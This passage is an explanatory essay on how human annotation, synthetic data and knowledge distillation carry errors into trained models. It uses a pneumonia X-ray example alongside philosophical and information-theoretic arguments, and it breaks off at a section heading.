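# How synthetic data, human annotation and knowledge distillation affect what a trained model learns about its target

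## How the world reaches a trained model: labels, generated data and teachers

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Developers usually want the model to capture something in the world, such as which patients are ill or whether a program works, but training gives it only records. People make some of those records, for example when doctors label scans or paid workers choose the better of two answers. Other models now generate many of the others, and many current models learn partly by imitating another model's outputs. Each of these sources can introduce errors, and how an error affects training depends on its source.

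### One thousand X-rays

Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. The *target*, the thing in the world that the model should capture, is whether the patient has pneumonia. The hospital does not know this for certain about anyone, so developers use radiologists' readings as a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that takes the place of the target. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and that the radiologists miss 30 percent of these cases and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other patients.

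| | Read as pneumonia | Read as healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has pneumonia | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Healthy | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The hospital's file then has 40 false labels among its 180 positives and another 60 among its negatives. Practitioners call such labels the *ground truth*, meaning that they treat them as correct for training or testing, whether or not the labels match the target. A model that reproduced every label would score 100 percent against this ground truth but 90 percent against the target, and someone with only the file could not detect the difference.

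Some researchers use the term "ground truth" more strictly than others. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, found that some mean the best available measure of an outside fact, while others mean whatever labels the labellers assign. A third group doubts that a single correct answer exists and treats disagreement among labellers as information.

The error rates in the example are invented, but they are not pessimistic. Two radiologists who erred independently at these rates would reach a kappa of about 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, cite lower kappas of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischaemia from EEG recordings. They add that raters can differ without anyone being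 wrong, because some objects are ambiguous or legitimately belong to several classes. In such tasks, the target itself may be unclear.

The *causal history* of a model's knowledge is the chain of events by which facts about the world shaped its weights. In the hospital, infected tissue casts a shadow on the film, a radiologist interprets the film and labels it, and the label then shapes the weights during training. A second hospital that labelled its films from laboratory tests might produce a model with almost identical outputs, but its causal history would not include a radiologist's judgement.

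### Human annotation

An *annotator* is a person or model that assigns labels or preferences to training examples. The simplest human annotation is a class label, such as "pneumonia". Annotators also write examples for a model to imitate, such as a radiology report or a worked answer to an exam question.

Preference comparisons require less from annotators. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators read pairs of research reports, with every sign of which system wrote them removed, and had to pick one without giving scores. They also wrote one to three sentences of justification, which the researchers used for auditing but not for training. So if an annotator preferred a report despite a false claim in it, the preference label doesn't record the false claim.

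Developers commonly use annotators' choices between two answers to train a reward model, which predicts what annotators would prefer. They then adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the annotators' choices are a proxy for the target, which is the quality of an answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

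### Synthetic data

*Synthetic data* are training data produced by a model or simulator rather than recorded from the world. The model that produces them is called the *generator*. The term "synthetic data" covers several practices, which relate the data to the world in quite different ways.

In simulation, a program written by people links the world to the model. Offenhuber describes Microsoft's Face Synthetics, a set of rendered 3D characters with randomised features, expressions and lighting. Because the program places each nose, the labels for nose position can be exact. It is uncertain whether the rendered faces resemble real ones closely enough.

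Free generation relies on what the generator has already learned. Because scans of rare brain tumours are scarce, researchers have used MRI images generated by one model to train another to recognise real tumours. If the generator has learned incorrectly what such a tumour looks like, the image and its label will be consistent with each other, but both will mislead the model trained on them.

A *rewrite* starts from an existing document, the seed text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) gives a typical prompt, an instruction to restate a web page as a full article in the high-quality English of Wikipedia. The rewrite takes its content from the seed text, including any mistakes, and the generator can add mistakes of its own. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA applied five prompts to web pages of medium-high quality and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens (words or pieces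 of words).

Translation is another way of rewriting text. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports roughly 2.83 trillion tokens of generated text in 22 Indian languages. For twelve of those languages, a single model translated each document, graded the translation from 0 to 100, and rewrote any that scored below 75. NVIDIA concedes that this may bias the grades in favour of the model's own translations.

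With machine-assigned labels, the input is real and only the label comes from a model. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA used a Qwen3 model to sort paragraphs of court opinions into seven functions, such as facts, issue and conclusion. The hospital would do the same if it used last year's classifier to label this year's films.

Developers often use a *verifier*, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a person, to decide which generated examples to keep. The quality of the filtered data depends heavily on how well the verifier tracks the target. Offenhuber argues that synthetic data reverse the usual test of quality, because evidence must be traceable to its origin, whereas developers judge synthetic data by how well the resulting model performs. That judgment depends on what they measure performance against. If the hospital tests its model on the radiologists' file, a high score means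 the model agrees with the radiologists, including on the 60 patients they missed.

### Distillation

In *distillation*, one model, the *student*, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the *teacher*. Suppose a teacher looks at a film and gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7. A *hard label* keeps only the teacher's single choice, "pneumonia". A *soft label* keeps the full set of probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. The usual loss for soft labels, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

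−Σ q(a) log p(a) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for option a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over all options. The left side, the cross-entropy, is large when the student gives little probability to options that the teacher rates as likely. On the right, H(q) is the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student cannot change. Training can therefore only reduce the second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch that reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities coincide. A student that answers 0.7 has a loss of about 0.61 (with natural logarithms), and one that answers 0.9 has a loss of about 0.76. The second student does worse even if the patient does have pneumonia, because the patient's condition appears nowhere in the formula.

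For a language model, the options are the possible next tokens, often more than 100,000. A student can also learn from text that the teacher has written, with each token serving as a hard label. Such text is also synthetic data, so the terms "distillation" and "synthetic data" overlap. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), for example, counts prompting a strong model to write training data as distillation.

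The direction of the KL term matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher whose distribution has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. With the loss above, the student covers both peaks but also puts weight on the gap between them. With the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), it settles near one peak and puts little weight on the other. So the student may produce outputs that the teacher would hardly ever give, or it may lose some of the teacher's alternatives.

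Learning from the teacher's text also has a practical limitation, because once a student makes a wrong step in a calculation, the teacher's worked solution no longer shows how to continue. *On-policy* distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. Song and Zheng caution that even a capable teacher can mislead after a student's mistake, since it is then continuing a text that it would not have written.

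### Where each enters a language model

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, many of them from the web. *Mid-training* continues on a smaller, more selective mix of data. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. The boundaries between these stages are a convention. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition, and *It's All Training* (2026) merges all the stages into one, using a corpus generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

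Developers already use synthetic text in pretraining. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* on 20 trillion tokens, and filtered web pages together with synthetic versions of web pages made up about 49 percent of the first 15 trillion. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it filtered auto-generated and templated pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models trained on other models' output. The two policies are compatible because NVIDIA chose its seed texts and its generator, while a crawler collects whatever machine-written pages it finds.

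Distillation can also start before post-training. The smaller model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* trained on a trillion tokens to imitate a larger teacher model. At each position, it received the teacher's probabilities for the 128 most likely next tokens. Its loss gave a weight of 0.9 to matching the teacher and 0.1 to predicting the actual next token in the text.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest public record of mid-training, and describes a family of models whose developers released all the training data. About 58 percent of their 100-billion-token mid-training mix came from sources that they mark as synthetic. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and a Qwen model wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. Other recipes use less generated text, such as the mix of mostly natural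 software-engineering data described in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). That paper also criticizes technical reports for rarely explaining how developers build mid-training data.

Models and programs did much of the work one would expect human annotators to do in post-training the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. For Olmo 3, this stage used about 2.3 million prompts, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, models from two other developers, wrote much of the reasoning and many of the answers. The next stage used 200,000 preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer in each pair from a strong Qwen model and the rejected one from a much weaker Qwen model, without anyone comparing the two. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produced its own attempts.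 Programs scored the mathematics and code, and another language model graded the open-ended chat.

In *DeepSeek-V4*, the model learned to grade answers against rubrics from only a minimal set of human annotations. DeepSeek then used on-policy distillation to combine more than ten specialist teachers into one student. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* described the sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation as standard, and credited essentially all of the model's gains to better synthesised data and training environments. So among developers who publish their recipes, a good deal of human judgement now reaches a new model indirectly, through models that learned from people earlier.

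### How errors travel

The table of X-rays does not show why the radiologists missed 60 patients, but the reason matters more than the number for a model that learns from them. *Random error* averages out over many examples. If fatigue caused the misses, so that each reader overlooked a different 30 percent, a majority vote of three independent readers would cut the misses from 60 to about 43 and the false alarms from 40 to about 6. More readers would cut them further. *Systematic error* goes in the same direction every time. If the 60 patients all had faint, early infections that no radiologist can see on a film, any number of readers would miss all 60 and agree with each other on every one.

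Errors can be random across individual examples but still systematic in their effect on the overall rate. The radiologists miss more cases of pneumonia than they wrongly diagnose, so 18 percent of patients in the file are labeled as having it when the true share is 20 percent. This happens even if chance alone decides which films they misread, and collecting more films read in the same way will not correct the underestimate.

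A model can repeat its source's error, make it larger or smaller, or add a new one. If it misses the same 60 faint infections that the radiologists missed, it shows *inheritance*, meaning the error stays the same size. If it misses 90 because it has learned to treat moderately faint shadows as healthy too, it shows *amplification*. If it misses only 30, it has reduced the error. It may also add a new error, for instance by flagging healthy patients whose films came from a portable scanner, even though the radiologists had read those films correctly.

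Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) note in *Residual-as-Teacher* that in distillation, a student trained on a teacher's outputs can beat one trained on the original data, because the teacher has smoothed out noise in the labels. But a student that directly imitates its teacher also inherits the teacher's systematic bias. They proved that for one family of curve-fitting methods, with a biased teacher that learned from a different mix of cases, the imitating student's error stays above a fixed level however much data it receives. Inspecting the data will not always reveal what the student inherits, since a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect known as subliminal learning.

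### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and none is enough alone. Philosophical argument can clarify whether it matters in itself that a model learned about pneumonia from another model rather than from patients, but it can't supply error rates. A theorem is guaranteed to hold only under its assumptions, which may be false in practice; radiologists, for example, may not err independently. Researchers can audit a dataset by re-examining its labels and counting the bad ones, but they can't tell from the count alone what a model learned from them. Training experiments give the best evidence of cause because the experimenter can change the labels and hold everything else fixed, but cost usually limits them to small models and short runs. Observation of released models and the web covers the systems people use, but their developers change many things at once and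 disclose only some of them, so it is hard to trace a flaw to its source.

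## Philosophical arguments about whether the source of a model's knowledge matters

A model can learn to detect pneumonia from radiologists' readings, laboratory tests or another model's outputs, and each source will usually leave it with different errors, which experiments can measure. Philosophers have also asked whether the source matters in itself. If it does, two models with the same errors could still differ in what people can learn from them, what their words are about, or whether they know anything. A related argument from information theory is that data generated by a model cannot contain anything new about the world.

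### Understanding the world through a model

Scientists often use neural networks whose inner workings nobody can follow. Sullivan (2019), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that this opacity limits what scientists can understand about the world less than *link uncertainty* does, which is a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target. She illustrates this with a much simpler model. In 1971 Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 percent of its neighbours were of the other kind. After several rounds the board was segregated. Someone can learn from this without following individual coins, but only how mild preferences could segregate a city. To explain why real cities are segregated, they also need evidence that such preferences drive real moves, and researchers tested that only about twenty years later.

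She then compares three equally opaque networks. One classifies photographs of moles, and doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts illness from medical records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of tests did not help identify who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third network guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, with 91 percent accuracy for men when it had five pictures of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also relied on grooming and on the conventions of profile pictures. People can learn a good deal about skin cancer from the mole classifier, less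 about disease from Deep Patient, and very little about the origins of sexual orientation from the face classifier. Because the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan attributes this difference to link uncertainty.

This conclusion is less secure if understanding why a patient will fall ill requires grasping how each entry in the record contributes to the prediction. In that case, opacity hinders understanding however good the outside evidence is. Sullivan herself requires that users know roughly which features a model relies on.

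On her account, the source of the labels determines which links need evidence. A hospital that trains a model on radiologists' readings needs evidence that the readings track pneumonia. A hospital that distils a model trained on those readings also needs evidence about that model. But either hospital could test its own model directly against laboratory results. Good results would support the link between the model and pneumonia wherever the labels came from, so the source would matter only as a guide to what needs checking.

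The source of a model's knowledge can be an important guide to how the model should be used. Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* describes a network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and rated patients with asthma as low risk. Their risk was low because of the treatment hospitals already gave them. The correlation was real, but a doctor who used the model to plan treatment might have withheld the care that kept these patients alive. Knowing how the records came about exposes this problem, which more testing against recorded deaths would not have done.

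Some philosophers doubt that networks represent their targets at all, since a network's calculations look nothing like a disease. Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, replies that Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation looks nothing like a city either, since it leaves out moving costs and institutional racism. She treats networks as *toy models*, highly idealised models that can still support true conclusions. She favours an interpretive view of representation, on which a model represents its target if some key translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. A colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama supports the same conclusions about him as an ordinary one if the viewer knows the colours are inverted. By the same reasoning, shrinking a photograph of a mole to 299 by 299 pixels need not stop a classifier from representing moles.

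Kieval objects in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that people who train generic networks supply no such key. Schelling's coins stand for people and the empty squares for vacant houses, but nobody decides what a given weight stands for. Users just read off the predictions. Kieval therefore argues that generic networks fail to represent on *substantive* accounts, which treat representation as a real relation between model and target. *Deflationary* accounts require only a practice of drawing justified conclusions from the model. Networks may meet that requirement, but only if philosophers loosen it so far that representation risks becoming trivial. Kieval argues that probing a trained network afterwards does not solve the problem, because it mainly explains the network rather than the target.

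Kieval's remedy is to build theory into the architecture. AlphaFold2, which predicts the structures of proteins, requires its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, as real distances must. Such constraints give scientists some reason to think the network has learned genuine structure. This criterion is awkward to apply to distillation. Suppose developers trained a generic network to copy AlphaFold2 until the two made the same predictions. The copy's architecture would contain no theory about proteins. Either the copy fails to represent proteins despite predicting their structures just as well, or the theory built into its teacher counts towards whether it represents them, in which case representation depends partly on causal history.

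### Whether a model's words refer

Sceptics question whether the name "Giuseppe Peano" in a language model's sentence refers to the mathematician, as people naturally assume. They argue that the model has received only strings of symbols, and that the arrangement of symbols does not determine what they stand for.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply that human reference does not work the way this objection assumes. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his use of "Peano" refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about him fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, the name would refer to nobody.

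Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the history of the word separates Luke from the ants. Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They also draw on Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people hold the same beliefs about "water", yet the word refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there. The text that trains a language model has this kind of history, so a lack of experience does not prevent the model's words from referring. Whether they refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. They allow that membership may require a minimal intention to use words as others do, but warn against requiring more of models than of small children.

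Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history alone cannot determine what it refers to. The history of "water" on Earth explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, which plays no part in that history, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, which was also present whenever people used the word in the presence of H₂O. Ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, who might use "water" only for pure samples, but Ostertag notes that chemists also vary their use with the occasion. He adds that the historical account draws on the work of Saul Kripke, who required each person who learns a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if reference did not require them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

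The oxygen example shows that history alone does not determine what "water" refers to, whether a person or a model uses the word. Something else must narrow the reference, and it need not be a conscious intention. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for a model's internal state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of human writing, and training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the model succeed. They argue that fine-tuning for factual accuracy can meet the second condition, since success then depends on how the world is. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference from human language but argues that history leaves out how a model uses what it inherits. According to Rhee, training turns patterns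 in how people use an expression into numerical relations inside the model, which gives the model at most a derivative form of reference.

These accounts are more difficult to apply to text written by a model. Suppose a student learns about Peano only from a generator's output. For Mandelkern and Linzen, this may simply add a link to the chain. Luke could have read his sentence on a photocopy and still referred to Peano, even though a photocopier has no intentions. Kripke's condition is harder to satisfy. If the generator refers to nobody, the student has no reference to preserve at that link, unless it can somehow defer to the people who wrote the generator's training data. And if the generator invents a doctor's name for a made-up case report, the name has no history leading back to any doctor. The student receives that name and "Peano" as the same kind of string, although only "Peano"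 belongs to a real person.

Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection condition, the training method also matters. A student model trained only to imitate a generator succeeds when it agrees with the generator, whether or not the generator is right about Peano. Later fine-tuning against facts could supply the missing connection to Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text alone may sometimes be enough, as when a model that predicts moves in a board game comes to track the board.

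Referring to something does not make a model accurate about it. Luke's message refers to Peano but is false, and a student model trained on a million such sentences could refer to Peano every time and still be wrong about everything he did.

### Testimony and generated evidence

People learn much of what they know from what others tell them, which philosophers call *testimony*. An old question about testimony is whether a student can know something that the teacher does not. If distillation resembles testimony, the same question applies to student models.

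According to the *Transmission View*, a hearer can't gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that the view's defenders compare testimony with memory, since nobody can remember today what they never knew. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's counterexample is Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She teaches her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and her pupils believe her. Knowledge requires belief, so Stella does not know this, but her pupils apparently do.

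A defender of the Transmission View can reply that the textbooks' authors had the knowledge and Stella merely passed it on, much as a generator rewrites a seed text. Another of Lackey's cases blocks this reply. An eye doctor wrongly warns Persia that her eye drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells Fred. Given what the doctor said, Persia is not justified in trusting her eyes, so she does not know there was a badger. Fred, who has not heard about the drops, can learn it from her even though nobody before him in the chain knew it.

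In both cases the speaker's statement is reliable even though something is wrong with the speaker's own belief. The comparison with distillation holds insofar as a student model can learn correct answers from a teacher model whether or not the teacher believes or knows anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* makes a similar point about human readers. It argues that a model's outputs mean nothing, but that readers can still acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from them.

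Lackey's case of Quinn gives a reason to doubt that a student model knows what it learns from its teacher. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but Lackey denies that Quinn knows it, because no amount of contrary evidence would have changed his mind. A student trained only to match its teacher's probabilities is in much the same position. Its loss does not depend on the patient, so it would have learned the opposite answer just as readily if its teacher had given it.

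Ordinary distillation also lacks some features of testimony. Pupils can withhold belief when they notice that a teacher is joking or has contradicted herself. Some philosophers think that a speaker who tells you something also gives you an assurance, which helps to justify your belief. A table of probabilities provides no such assurance, although this may not matter much, since an eavesdropper seems as justified as the person addressed. The content also differs, because Stella gives her pupils a sentence, while a soft label contains the teacher model's probability for every option. Some models have outperformed the model that rewrote their training data, whereas a class that only repeats Stella's lesson cannot improve on it.

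If a teacher's output can pass on knowledge, it might also serve as evidence. Khosrowi and Finn examine this possibility in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, using an example from archaeology. Researchers have built a system that completes 3D models of broken Iberian pottery, and archaeologists rated its reconstructions between good and very good. Khosrowi and Finn imagine a stronger successor, AlphaPot, which accurately restores test pots whose original shape is known. An archaeologist then gives it a fragment of a pot that nobody has seen whole. They ask whether AlphaPot's reconstruction is evidence of what the pot looked like or only a hypothesis that needs evidence.

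Khosrowi and Finn argue that even if AlphaPot can only work out what its training data already imply, as a sceptic would say, its output can be what the philosopher Wendy Parker calls *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. An archaeologist who has never studied the thousands of scanned pots can learn from the reconstruction that those scans support a certain shape. Khosrowi and Finn also sketch a bolder claim, that if a pattern exists only once someone or something finds a useful way to describe the pots, then AlphaPot adds a pattern that was not in the data before. Its output would then be new evidence for anyone who could not have found that pattern. Someone who thinks that patterns exist in the pots whether or not anyone finds them can reject that premise.

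The more modest claim is enough for training. A student model may learn the pattern from AlphaPot's reconstructions even if it could not have extracted it from the scans. But the reconstructions deserve trust only because AlphaPot was tested on pots of known shape, and a thousand generated pots do not provide as much evidence as a thousand new finds would.

### The argument that generated data add nothing

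Information theory offers a more sweeping objection to synthetic data. It represents the path from the world to the student as a chain:

W → D → G → S → M

Here W is the part of the world that matters, D the data recorded from it, G the generator, S the synthetic data and M the student. Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item immediately before it. *Mutual information*, written I(W; D), measures in bits how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about W. The *data-processing inequality* then gives

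I(W; M) ≤ I(W; S) ≤ I(W; G) ≤ I(W; D)

so the student cannot hold more information about the world than the original data did. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. For the link from data to generator, it splits the information that D and G jointly hold about W in two ways:

I(W; D) + I(W; G | D) = I(W; G) + I(W; D | G)

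The vertical bar means that the variable after it is already known. Someone who already has D learns nothing more about W from G, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(W; G) cannot exceed I(W; D). The same reasoning applies to the later links.

In the hospital example, uncertainty about whether a given patient has pneumonia starts at 0.72 bits, and the radiologists' reading removes 0.27 bits. If a generator copied the readings but flipped one in ten at random, its label would remove only 0.15 bits, and no further processing of that label could recover the other 0.12.

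*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for Fisher information, which measures how precisely one can estimate an unknown quantity from a sample. Suppose the hospital estimates the share of patients with pneumonia from 1,000 accurate diagnoses. The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its random error, is about 1.3 percentage points. If the hospital generated a million artificial patients from those records and treated them as real, the calculated standard error would fall to 0.04 points, but the estimate would be no better.

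These theorems are correct, but the argument against synthetic data holds only if the chain also describes how developers train models. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), a set of introductory notes on information theory, states the inequality on the condition that there are no additional sources of information, and many training pipelines have some. A generator that rewrites a web page draws on the page as well as on its own weights. If the page reports a drug trial that the generator never learned about, the student can learn facts about the trial from the rewrite that are not in the generator's weights.

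Verifiers can bring in information too. If V stands for a verifier's verdicts, Li and colleagues show that the limit becomes

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D) + I(W; V | D)

The added term is the information the verdicts provide about the world beyond the data. A single accept-or-reject verdict can add at most one bit. Random sampling supplies candidates but no information about which are right, so generating a hundred answers adds nothing until something selects among them. People who choose which outputs to keep add information in the same way, along with their own systematic errors.

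The verdicts must also remain independent of the model being trained. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that had to infer what users wanted and was trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. The answers it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer each time, until it rejected nearly all of them.

Another weakness of mutual information is that it ignores how hard information is to extract. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so writing them next to it adds no information in this sense, but a learner that cannot factor large numbers would still gain a great deal from seeing them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that started from the rules and used no human games. The rules are short and determine what good play is, but AlphaZero needed heavy computation to reach superhuman play.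 The paper proposes *epiplexity*, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that computation can increase it.

This explains why generated solutions to mathematics problems can teach a student model something even when the axioms already imply every step. Computation helps much less with facts that no rule determines. If the hospital's films and records contain no trace of a patient's infection, no amount of computation on them will reveal it. Finzi and colleagues also caution that a model may extract a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task.

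The chain also leaves out any real data that the student trains on directly. One of NVIDIA's students, for example, learned from the actual text as well as from its teacher. The limit for such a student is the information in both sources together, which is at least as much as the information in the real data alone. That doesn't guarantee a better student, because mutual information does not measure accuracy. A model that called every ill patient healthy and every healthy patient ill would carry the full 0.72 bits. Adding synthetic data can therefore make a student less accurate without contradicting the theorem.

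### Two identical models with different histories

Suppose two hospitals train models that end up with identical weights. One hospital used films labelled from laboratory tests. The other used labels generated by a third model and arrived at the same weights by coincidence. The two models give the same output for every film, so they have the same error rates on any test. Anyone who judges training data only by the resulting model's performance has no reason to prefer either set of labels.

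For Sullivan, too, the difference should disappear once people know that the two models have the same weights, because evidence linking one model to pneumonia then supports the other equally. Until then, the hospital that used laboratory tests may have better grounds for trusting its model.

Mutual information can distinguish the two histories only because it describes a training procedure across the different ways the world might have been, not one set of weights. If someone had drawn the same weights at random, the mutual information between world and weights would be zero, but the model would diagnose patients exactly as well as the other two.

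A language model's training history may affect what its words refer to. If two identical models were trained, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, and each belonged to its local speech community, Mandelkern and Linzen's account implies that "water" would refer to H₂O in the first model's output and to XYZ in the second's. The conditions that Coelho Mollo and Millière propose also allow the two models' internal states to differ in content, because that content depends on what training selected the states for. A model with randomly drawn weights would resemble the ants, but an ordinary copy of a trained model's file would not, because its weights come from the original's training.

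Internalists about meaning deny any such difference. They hold that what a speaker means depends only on what is inside the speaker, so identical models must mean the same thing, if they mean anything. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, replied to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. Anyone who thinks all language models' outputs are meaningless will also deny a difference in meaning.

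Hospitals are far more likely to encounter two models that have different weights but agree on every film in a test set. How the models were trained can then give a reason to expect them to disagree on other films. For example, they may disagree on films from a portable scanner if one model learned from such films paired with laboratory test results and the other copied a teacher that had never seen any.

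## What mathematics shows about learning from imperfect annotators and teachers

In training, a radiologist who labels X-rays and a teacher model that scores them both provide a substitute for the patient's true condition, and both are sometimes wrong. Given assumptions about how the source goes wrong, one can calculate what a learner will learn to predict. Most of the results below describe an ideal learner with unlimited data, so they show which errors would remain however much data was added.

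### From true probabilities to label probabilities

Take all the patients whose films look alike to the model, and let p be the share of them who have pneumonia. Annotators miss a fraction a of the ill patients and wrongly flag a fraction b of the healthy ones. A "pneumonia" label can then arise in two ways. Either the patient is ill and the annotator notices, which has probability p(1 − a), or the patient is healthy and the annotator raises a false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)b. Adding the two gives

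probability of a "pneumonia" label = b + (1 − a − b)p

*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, calls this *class-conditional noise* because the error rates depend only on the patient's true class. For the hospital's radiologists, a is 0.30 and b is 0.05, so the formula becomes 0.05 + 0.65p. Across all patients, p is 0.20, so the share of positive labels in the hospital's file is 0.18.

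With enough films, a model learns these label probabilities. If it then outputs the more likely label, it calls a film positive only when 0.05 + 0.65p exceeds 0.5, which requires p to exceed about 0.69.

| True probability of pneumonia | Probability of a "pneumonia" label | Likelier label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.18 | Healthy |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | Healthy |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | Healthy |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | Even |
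| 0.80 | 0.57 | Pneumonia |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | Pneumonia |

The model therefore gives the wrong answer for films with a true probability between 0.50 and 0.69. If 100 patients all had films with a probability of 0.60, the radiologists, who may also know the patients' symptoms, would miss 18 of the 60 ill patients and wrongly flag 2 of the 40 healthy ones. The model would call all 100 healthy and miss all 60 ill patients, amplifying the radiologists' errors even though chance alone decided which patients they got wrong.

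A hospital that knew a and b could correct this by lowering the cut-off. A film with even odds of showing the condition has a 0.375 probability of being labelled positive, so the model should call a film positive whenever its predicted probability exceeds 0.375. Natarajan and colleagues prove that this adjusted rule is the best one for predicting the true condition. They make the same correction during training by weighting mistakes on positive labels by 0.625 and mistakes on negative labels by 0.375. On one artificial dataset, their methods reached more than 88 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels corrupted. Such corrections need more data as a + b approaches 1, because the labels then carry little information about the patients.

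Hospitals rarely know these rates and usually can't work them out from the labels alone. The 2023 paper *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* makes this point in general for a learner that has only labels. The table shows why. A label probability of 0.44 fits both a film with p = 0.60 read by these radiologists and a film with p = 0.44 read by perfect ones, but the best decision is "pneumonia" for the first and "healthy" for the second. One exception is a problem with two equally common classes, where the share of positive labels in the whole file equals the label probability of a film with p = 0.50 and so gives the right cut-off.

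The same distortion misleads anyone who checks a model's probabilities against the labels. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 80 percent of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.8 really have pneumonia. The radiologists would label only 57 percent of those patients positive. A developer who trusted the labels would lower the model's correct probability of 0.80 to 0.57. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that collecting more examples, averaging the annotators' labels or taking a majority vote does not generally remove this bias. They invert the formula and replace each label, 1 or 0, with (label − b)/(1 − a − b). A positive label then counts as 1.46 and a negative one as −0.08, and the average over these patients is again 0.80.

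### Noise that leaves the best decision unchanged

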